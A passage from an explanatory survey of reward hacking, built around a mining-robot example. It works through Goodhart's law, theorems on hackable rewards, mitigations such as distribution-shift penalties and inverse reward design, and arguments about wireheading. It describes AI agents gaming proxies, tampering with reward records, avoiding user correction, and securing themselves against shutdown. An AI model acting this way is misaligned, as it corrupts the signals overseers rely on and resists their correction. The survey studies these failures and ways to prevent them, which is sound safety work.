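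Still, the theorem is awkward for supporters of short rewards. If the true reward covers everything people care about, a reward that specifies only a narrow task, such as bringing up ore, is always a hackable proxy for it. Skalse and colleagues infer that reward functions must encode broad human values or risk hacking, and they think encoding those values may be intractable.

### Four ways in which a measure fails

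Hackability means only that a harmful change of policy exists. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how optimisation can lead to such a change. It distinguishes four varieties of the law by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. The option with the highest score usually has an error in its favour. Suppose the mine's owners try out many versions of the robot. True output averages 20 tonnes a shift across the versions, with a standard deviation of 2, and the scale's error has the same standard deviation. A version that scores 26 tonnes will then deliver about 23 on average, which is less than the owners expected but still better than the average robot. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no inexact measure avoids this. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents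 that are part of the world they reason about, nevertheless treats it as the easiest variety to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the error, in this case by lowering the estimate from 26 to 23.

This mild outcome depends on the shape of the error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. They find only a weak form of Goodhart's law if the error follows a normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. For example, if a scale occasionally jams and registers 500 tonnes, nearly all the best-scoring shifts would be ones in which it jammed.

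In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range where anyone has observed how it relates to the goal. Between 15 and 25 tonnes a shift, each additional tonne earns the mine's owners more money. At 40 tonnes, the cutting cracks the tunnel roof and the mine has to close. *Embedded Agency* notes that such a sharp change is harder to anticipate than random error because it doesn't show up in typical behaviour.

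Causal Goodhart occurs when an agent changes the measure without affecting the goal. Suppose the richest seam is also the wettest, so damp loads have contained the most ore in the past. Dampness is correlated with ore but doesn't cause it, so if the owners reward dampness, the robot can earn the reward by hosing down its loads without mining any more ore.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. If the owners keep whichever leased robots score highest on the scale, the manufacturer can program its robots to pick up ballast just before the exit. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A reward-hacking robot could be an example of either causal or adversarial Goodhart, depending on whether one regards it as the owners' tool or as a party with its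 own goals.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to be about regressional error. The second objection matters because, if ordinary random error counts as failure, the claim that no reward survives optimisation is true of every inexact measure but not very alarming. The claim is worrying only if the failure comes from one of the other mechanisms or from error with a thick tail. Experiments have covered these mechanisms unevenly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when language models optimise learned rewards, but warned that their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and that their formulas may break down once models become capable of them.

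### Neglect as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that any agent that responds to its evaluation will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model, in which an employee shifts effort from tasks the employer can't measure to tasks the employer can.

In their version, a job has N dimensions of quality and the evaluation covers K of them, with K < N. The designer gives dimension i a weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension a reward weight $r_i$. The agent divides a limited amount of effort as if its own weights were

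$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is measured}\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's actual aims, drives the agent. Each hour spent on a dimension improves it less than the hour before. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured dimensions than the designer would want, and that the overall result is worse than the best possible.

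Suppose that the mine's owners value bringing up ore and maintaining the tunnel equally, that the quality of each task grows with the square root of the hours spent on it, and that the evaluation covers only ore. The ideal division of a ten-hour shift is five hours each. With λ = 0.5 and all the w and r weights equal to 1, the robot spends eight hours on ore and two on the tunnel, and the owners lose about 5 percent of the possible value. In the omitted-attributes theorem, the loss has no limit. It is much smaller here because the agent still gives some weight to what the designer wants.

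Wang and Huang's more ambitious claim concerns agents with many tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and so does some fraction α of the pairs of tools that must work together. With T tools, the number of dimensions is at least

$$N(T) \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and a hundred give at least 5,050. An evaluation budget of five checks per tool would cover up to 91 percent of 55 dimensions but only 10 percent of 5,050. Unless the number of checks grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, coverage falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking then grows without bound.

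The result about coverage follows from the assumptions, but the conclusion about harm does not. Wang and Huang's proof appeals to their earlier proposition for the idea that less coverage means more distortion. That proposition compares an agent with the ideal, not one level of coverage with another. The mining example can be extended to any number of equally valuable dimensions. If the evaluation covers a fraction k of them, the robot achieves

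$$\frac{1+k}{\sqrt{1+3k}}$$

of the best possible value. The loss is 5.1 percent when half the dimensions are measured, 3.5 percent when a tenth are, and only 0.5 percent when a hundredth are. With so few measured dimensions to draw effort away, the robot divides nearly all its time among the rest in the right proportions. If the evaluation drives the robot more strongly, with λ = 0.9, the loss rises from 23 percent at half coverage to 42 percent at a tenth, then falls back to 23 percent at a hundredth. More tools can therefore make neglect worse over some range, but the model doesn't imply that they always do.

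One objection is that designers could judge the finished job as a whole instead of checking each interaction separately. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But their own formula for what the designer wants is a weighted sum of all N qualities, which is also a single number, and an agent rewarded with exactly that number would not neglect any of them. The effect of an overall score depends on which qualities affect it and by how much. Whether a real overall judgement picks up the right qualities is an empirical question, which can't be settled by counting dimensions.

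### Fixed objectives and capable agents

A loss of 5 percent, or even 42 percent, is not a catastrophe. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix a failure once they have seen it. They worry that there may be too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

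Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The higher one, the contemporary value $V_0$, is the expected true reward of the best uninformed policy. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower one, the primordial value $\bar V$, is the expected true reward when a superintelligent robot maximises a reward unrelated to anything people want. Such a robot might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two baselines.

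Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designers' wishes the proxy must contain if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{bits of information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The second factor measures the distance between two probabilities, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the lower-baseline case. This factor is roughly the information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p accounts for the possibility that the agent cannot bring that outcome about. Each outcome has a chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these averages. If p is small, the proxy must contain a long list of safe alternatives.

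For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 and $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001. The distance is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits of information about the designers' wishes. Each comparison of two answers by a person supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 billion comparisons. A hand-written penalty takes perhaps a few thousand bits of program text, so even a long hand-written reward would fall far short.

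Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures for their own example, an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. They suppose that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the list needs millions or billions of outcomes. However, the theorem is about the information needed to find some safe outcome, not to describe a particular one in full. The two amounts are similar only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare among possible outcomes.

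The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one flooded tunnel is bad would reveal nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. In this version, p is the chance that a group can be reached. They argue that p could still be tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. Suppose instead that one group consists of every outcome in which the robot leaves the mine as it found it. Almost any mine allows such an outcome, so p is close to 1 and the bound shrinks from billions of bits to about four. The argument is therefore much weaker if an agent can learn broad categories of safe behaviour.

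The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then maximises that proxy fully. Marklund and colleagues note that today's systems are usually trained for a limited time and then deployed with frozen parameters, so they don't explicitly maximise an objective in use.

The paper's last theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that optimises less hard. However little information a proxy may contain, some proxy within that limit and some degree of optimisation pressure give a better result than the contemporary value. (The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others.)

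### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a way to judge how much optimisation a flawed reward can withstand. They consider Skalse and colleagues' standard unrealistic because only a rescaled copy of the true reward can meet it. They require only that a proxy be correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits. The reference policy might be ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Laidlaw (2025) explains in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that this policy represents the behaviour the designers had in mind, or had data about, when they made the reward. Such a proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward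 Hacking* (2025) also calls this definition less strict than Skalse and colleagues'.

In a traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues used the average speed of all vehicles as a proxy for the true reward, which was the negative of total commuting time. The two are correlated under normal driving. When the researchers optimised the proxy alone, the self-driving cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while drivers on the ramps were stuck. The correlation had never applied to that situation, because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp.

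Their theorem bounds the damage from such departures. Let R be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy and r their correlation under the reference policy, and let each σ be a standard deviation under that policy. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy could do slightly worse than the reference. If the reference policy never hauls waste rock over the scale, a mining policy that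 does so has an infinite χ², and the bound guarantees nothing.

Developers of language models already penalise departures from an earlier model, but they usually compare the probabilities of individual actions. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can fail because small changes in actions can add up over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin each time led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalise differences in the states that a policy reaches. The table gives the median true reward in their experiments with the chi-squared penalty, where higher is better.

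| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

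In all five tasks, optimising the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the reference policy, and adding the penalty produced a better one. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the penalised policy achieved more than 80 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only about 11 percent, because the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions and staying close to the reference policy did little to make up for that.

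These results use the best penalty strength for each task, which the researchers could identify because they had the true reward. Designers who lack it would have to estimate the correlation, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any improvement is possible. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger learned model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that it could be hacked too with enough optimisation. The method also keeps agents close to existing practice, so a robot trained this way can't discover a radically better way to mine.

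### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot could also treat its written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted instead of taking it literally, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes. The designer chose that reward with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence only about those situations.

Their model assumes that designers tend to pick rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let $w^*$ be the weights of the true reward, $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote down, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features (such as time spent on grass) of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training. Then

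$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

where a larger β represents a more reliable designer. Using Bayes' rule, the robot works backwards from the written reward to a probability for each possible true reward. Two rewards that would lead to the same behaviour in training stay equally plausible, if they were so beforehand, even though the designer wrote down only one of them. The robot then plans cautiously, choosing behaviour that does well even under the worst of the plausible rewards.

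Suppose the mining robot's owners tested it in a mine where every load was ore. "10 points per tonne of weight" and "10 points per tonne of ore" would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot considers both equally likely. In a new mine it can bring up 20 tonnes of ore or 40 tonnes of waste rock. Ore earns 200 points under both readings, but waste rock earns 400 under one and nothing under the other. The robot compares the worst cases, 200 for ore and 0 for waste rock, and mines the ore. If it had averaged the two readings instead, ore and waste rock would have tied at 200.

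Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulated grids with a target, dirt and grass. The test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten about. A robot that took its reward literally often drove through the lava, because nothing in the reward discouraged it. The robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, because every possible weight on lava fitted the training equally well, which left the robot uncertain about lava's value. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain during training but different readings for lava, which one of them registered as the target. The robot that used inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors identified. Results were worse when the robot received only the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes mislabelled lava as the target before any reasoning about rewards began.

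Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava, because its caution applies equally to good surprises. The rewards it considers must also include something close to the true one. If the mining robot could not represent ore content separately from weight, it could never consider that the owners might have meant ore. The experiments used simple rewards and small maps, partly because the robot must solve a planning problem for each candidate reward.

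In the version that worked best, the robot took the worst plausible reward separately at each step. This amounts to maximising a new, more pessimistic reward function, so Skalse and colleagues' theorem still applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the larger benefit to come from letting the robot ask its designer about cases it is unsure of. Marklund and colleagues likewise propose that agents keep learning what people want while they work, which would remove their own theorem's assumption that the reward is fixed in advance.

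## The view that an agent that understands its reward will seize it

Even a perfect reward function has to run on hardware, whether a chip inside a robot or a separate computer. An agent that can tamper with that hardware can raise its score, however well its designers wrote the reward function. Some theorists argue that a sufficiently capable agent will do so.

### Eurisko

An early example comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat began developing in 1976. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to make discoveries in areas such as number theory, circuit design and a war game about fleets of spaceships. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as the concepts it studied, so heuristics could act on one another and create new ones. Each heuristic had a Worth, a number no higher than 1,000.

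Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes a new heuristic, H59, whose Worth quickly reached 999 for reasons nobody could see at first. Whenever Eurisko made a highly valued conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that H59 did nothing else of any use.

This kind of cheating was hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

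Eurisko produced H59 by recombining existing rules, and the scoring system then favoured it. Write access and a search for high scores were enough to exploit the reward, even though H59 did not understand it in any ordinary sense. An agent that can plan can also look for such opportunities instead of waiting for one to turn up by chance.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what ideal planners would do with such an opportunity. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace its observations with anything it likes. They compared four agents that plan equally well but value different things. All four have unlimited computing power and have explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

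One agent seeks reward, which it observes as a number between 0 and 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box is real but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, since even in a world without a box the agent cannot earn more than 1. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

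$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work needs to be about 67 percent sure that the box is real, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91 percent sure.

Another agent seeks a goal but judges only from its observations whether it has succeeded. Success loses half its value with each step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the world and faking the right observations takes three, the fake is worth 128 times as much, so the agent will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the box is real. An agent that values correct predictions also uses the box, to feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict.

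The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, does not consistently use the box. The box returns only what the agent has programmed it to return, so the agent would learn nothing about the world from it. The other three agents value something about their observations that the box can supply.

Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not rigorous theorems. For the reward-seeking agent, the conclusion is nearly true by definition, since an agent built to maximise an observed number will do so by the easiest route. *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. These arguments do not establish that a system produced by training will pursue its reward signal in the same way.

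### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues modelled an agent that can change the reward function itself. The agent moves around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each time step t, the agent receives

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the area})$$

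Each parameter θ is a tile on the grid that switches between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The parameters start with the wrong values, so the agent earns reward for rocks and not for diamonds. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters correctly.

Suppose the agent can collect one diamond and two rocks.

| Parameters (diamond, rock) | Best collection | Reward per step | Intended reward per step |
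|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by the user (+1, −1) | The diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Starting values (−1, +1) | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Changed by the agent (+1, +1) | Everything | 3 | −1 |

The agent earns the most reward by switching the diamond parameter to +1, staying away from the user and collecting everything. If the detour delays its collection by ten steps, it earns 3 points a step instead of 2, but for ten fewer steps. The detour therefore increases its total reward if the rocks would otherwise have spent more than 30 steps in the goal area. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering in this model, because the designers were relying on the correction.

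Everitt and colleagues look for such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to its reward. In the grid there are two such paths:

$$\text{action} \to \text{rocks and diamonds} \to \text{reward}$$

$$\text{action} \to \text{reward parameters} \to \text{reward}$$

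The designers want the agent to earn its reward by moving rocks and diamonds, but a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises its total reward by any available means. A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. For example, if the reward function already gave the maximum score in every situation, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper, and they propose designs that remove that reason.

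### From gaming to tampering

The parameter tiles count as part of the reward process only because the designers say so. The agent moves over them as it moves over any other square. Outside the grid, too, what counts as part of the reward process depends on the designers, which makes it hard to distinguish gaming from tampering.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, illustrates this in his 2019 post *Defining AI wireheading*. He imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. It could:

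- rewrite the counter that stores its reward
- change the signal on the wire that feeds the counter
- threaten the people who decide what signal to send
- take over the world's barometers and make them show high pressure
- build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air
- fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which raises the pressure everywhere.

Armstrong counts every case except the carbon dioxide one as clear wireheading. He considers that case an alignment failure, but not a central example of wireheading, because the AI really does raise the air pressure.

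The domes are harder to classify than his verdict suggests. The barometers inside them work properly, and the pressure there really is high. Everitt and colleagues would ask what conditions the designers relied on. If the designers assumed that the barometers would sample open air, the domes break that assumption and count as tampering. If they never considered where the barometers would sample air, the domes look more like gaming. The mining robot could do something similar by packing foam around its damage sensor, which would still work but would register fewer knocks.

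An agent that ranks strategies only by reward has no reason to stop at this boundary, wherever the designers draw it. It may also cross the boundary with ordinary actions. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves. A capable agent could perhaps use this bug to set the score directly, even if nobody had given it access to the program.

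### A reward that is never wrong

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent would have reason to tamper with its reward even if that reward measured exactly what people want. They imagine a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. Cohen explains the reasoning in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

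The argument's first assumption is that the agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as people do. Cohen compares the agent to someone who gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, the player must work out early what each game rewards.

Under one of the agent's hypotheses, the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box. Under another, the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been the same, so both models fit the agent's past data perfectly, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

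Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent has no strong initial bias towards the distal model, though Cohen accepts that some agents would have one. A chess program, for example, can explain its rewards with the simple hypothesis that it gets them for winning. The proximal model would require it to imagine a planet, a computer that simulates the game and a way to interfere with that computer, and Cohen thinks it would never take this seriously. But an agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its work already has most of what it needs to represent the proximal model.

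The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, and testing the two models must sacrifice little reward. Suppose it gives the proximal model a 1 percent chance of being right, gets 0.6 points per step now, and could get 1 point per step by controlling what the camera sees if that model is right. With a million steps left, testing the models would gain it about 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000 = 4,000 points on average, far more than the 0.6 points it would lose by giving up one step's reward for the test. With five steps left, the average gain would be only 0.02 points, so the agent wouldn't run that test.

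To test the models, the agent could put a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would follow the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model. The agent would then plan to maximise the number the camera sees, even though the magic box was working correctly.

The remaining two assumptions make this dangerous for people. One is that lasting control over the reward is physically possible for an agent with enough ways to act. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents, here the people trying to stop it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the outcome as an agent outcompeting people for energy and leaving them none to grow food. In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen assigns probabilities to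 the assumptions and argues that the chance of such a catastrophe is above 35 percent.

An interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this would change the proximal model only slightly. The operators would need some signal to cancel a reward, such as a button, and the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. But he thought enough such complications might make the proximal model too elaborate for the agent to consider, and said he would like someone to investigate this.

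Critics mostly attack the first assumption. In an online discussion of Cohen's essay, some objected that a competent agent keeps its final goals and adapts its methods to them, rather than taking its goals from the environment. A person playing a video game may know how to cheat and still not want a score earned by cheating. Another participant answered that an agent has to learn how its environment gives out rewards. That is true, but the dispute is about whether the agent would make reward its goal, and it could learn how rewards are given out without doing so.

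Designers may also be able to make the other assumptions false. Cohen has designed an agent that does not weigh the value of information in the usual way, and he thinks this could make it safe. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would have little reason to run the experiment. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that plans far ahead, acts in the open world and aims to maximise reward.

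### The Lebowski theorem and complex rewards

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, made a related point half-jokingly on Twitter in 2018. His "Lebowski theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, is that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function. Bach offered no proof, so it isn't really a theorem, but it is useful to compare the difficulty of the task with the difficulty of the hack.

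That comparison suggests that adding terms to a reward could make tampering relatively more attractive. An extra penalty or requirement usually makes a high score harder to earn without tampering, but it does not make the total harder to overwrite, because the total is a single number however many terms go into it.

The mining robot can serve as a test of this view. Suppose the record of its reward holds at most 1,000 points per shift, and the robot can try to write in that maximum. If the attempt fails, the owners cancel its reward for the shift. An attempt that succeeds with probability p yields 1,000p points on average, so the robot tries it if every other option would yield less. The table gives the probability of success above which tampering yields more than the alternatives, assuming the robot hasn't discovered how to switch off its damage sensor.

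| Alternatives the robot has discovered | Simple reward | Complex reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intended mining | 20% | 12% |
| Intended and reckless mining | 30% | 12% |
| Both kinds of mining, and hauling waste rock | 40% | 34% |

If an attack on the record has a 15 percent chance of success, a robot that knows only how to mine would leave the record alone under the simple reward and attack it under the complex one. The difference is largest when the robot has also discovered reckless mining. The damage penalty makes recklessness unprofitable, as the owners wanted, but it also leaves the robot with less to lose by tampering. The waste-rock loophole has the opposite effect, because a robot that can already earn 340 points by hauling waste has less reason to risk an attack.

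When the damage penalty is 500 points, a robot that knows only how to mine scores highest by standing still, so tampering is worth trying if it has any chance of success.

These results depend more on the scale of the reward than on the number of terms. If the owners multiplied every term of the original complex reward by five thirds, intended mining would earn 200 points again, and the threshold in the first row would be 20 percent under both rewards. The threshold depends on how close honest work comes to the highest score the record can hold. Similarly, in Ring and Orseau's formula, an agent that expects little from honest work needs less confidence in the delusion box before trying it.

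The number of terms also makes no difference when tampering is very easy or very hard. When tampering has a 90 percent chance of success, the robot attacks the record in every case in the table, and when the chance is 5 percent, it never does. Protecting the record could therefore do more to prevent tampering than shortening the reward.

### After the reward is secure

Bach's joke can be taken as reassuring, because an agent that has set its own reward to the maximum has no further reason to work, and perhaps no reason to do anything else. The mine's owners would lose a robot, but nobody would get hurt, just as the rats with electrodes in their brains endangered only themselves.

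In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the only alternative to the agent's own program is a "simpleton" that always sets its reward to zero. The agent can already get the maximum reward from the delusion box, so only the loss of its program can lower its reward. They argue that the best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

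They compare its use of the box with human drug use, but point out that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world, so it can watch for threats while it collects the maximum reward. They suggest that a similar agent that seeks a goal instead of reward might reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating whatever threatens it.

One of Cohen's interviewers objected that an agent could change a line of its own code far more easily than it could take over the world. Cohen answered that the change would not be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down. He expects the agent to secure its position before doing anything people would recognise as tampering.

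How much an agent gains by protecting itself depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose an agent has set its reward to the maximum and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown each day. It can expect about 100 days of reward. If it cuts the risk to 0.1 percent, it can expect about 1,000 days. An agent that adds up reward over a long future would put a lot of effort into reducing even small risks. One that counts only today's reward would gain almost nothing by protecting itself against later shutdown. Eurisko's H59 could not look ahead at all, and Lenat stopped it by moving some code.

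Cohen says it is unclear how to make an agent that simply maximises reward limit such efforts the way people do. People usually stop taking precautions when the remaining risk is too small to be worth the trouble. Designers might hope to get the same result by penalising effort, and the mining robot's complex reward does penalise energy use. But that penalty is only one term in the total, so once the robot has overwritten the total, it can use any amount of energy without losing a point.

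## The view that an agent can understand its reward without exploiting it

Overwriting the total in its record helps the mining robot only if it chooses plans by the number that will end up there. It could instead choose plans by how much ore they bring up, or do what training has inclined it to do. In either case, it could understand the record perfectly and have no reason to overwrite it.

### Judging a change by present goals

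In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument mathematically and found that it holds for only some agents.

In their model, an agent can replace its own utility function at any step. A utility function assigns a score to everything that has happened so far, so a reward function is a special case. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command sets its utility to the maximum whatever happens on the board.

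Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it adds up future utility. Let $u_t$ be its utility function at time t, $h_k$ the history up to a later step k, and γ the discount factor. An agent that Everitt, Filan and colleagues call hedonistic maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)$$

so it judges each future step by the function it will have by then. The other agents in the model judge the whole future by the function they have now:

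$$\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$$

An ignorant agent predicts the future as if changing its function would not change its behaviour, while a realistic agent takes that change into account.

Suppose the mining robot has the complex reward, knows only about intended and reckless mining, and could raise its payment from 10 points per tonne to 10,000. The damage penalty would then hardly matter, so the robot would mine recklessly. The table shows the score each kind of robot expects per shift.

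| Kind of agent | Leaves the payment alone | Raises the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 120 | 299,760 |
| Ignorant | 120 | 120 |
| Realistic | 120 | 60 |

The hedonistic robot raises the payment. The ignorant robot is indifferent, so it might raise the payment by accident, or damage its own circuits, without expecting any loss. The realistic robot foresees that raising the payment would lead to reckless mining, evaluates that mining at the old rates, and leaves the payment alone.

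Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later switches to will act just as well by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite its code, for example to run faster. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent won't modify its utility function if it makes only changes that strictly increase its expected utility. The later theorem drops that condition, so it also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

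These results depend heavily on how the theorists define the agent. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well, since it maximises the original utility by definition. The mathematics therefore shows that designers can specify, without contradiction, an agent that understands its reward function and won't rewrite it, but not whether training will produce one.

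### Using the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design of this kind in 2007 for agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. Everitt and colleagues, in their later work on reward tampering, call it current-reward-function optimisation. The mining robot would apply it as follows:

1. It predicts what each available plan would do to the mine. If a plan includes rewriting the payment, it can also predict the reckless mining that would follow.
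2. It scores every prediction with the reward function as it stands now.
3. It takes the first step of the plan with the highest score.
4. It then repeats the procedure with whatever reward function is in place at that point.

Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at time t and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at that time. At time k, a standard agent maximises the first sum below, and the redesigned agent maximises the second.

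$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The only difference is one subscript, but it removes the reason to raise the payment. It also removes the reason to write 1,000 points into the record, because the robot scores the predicted shift, not the stored total, and a shift spent breaking into the record brings up no ore.

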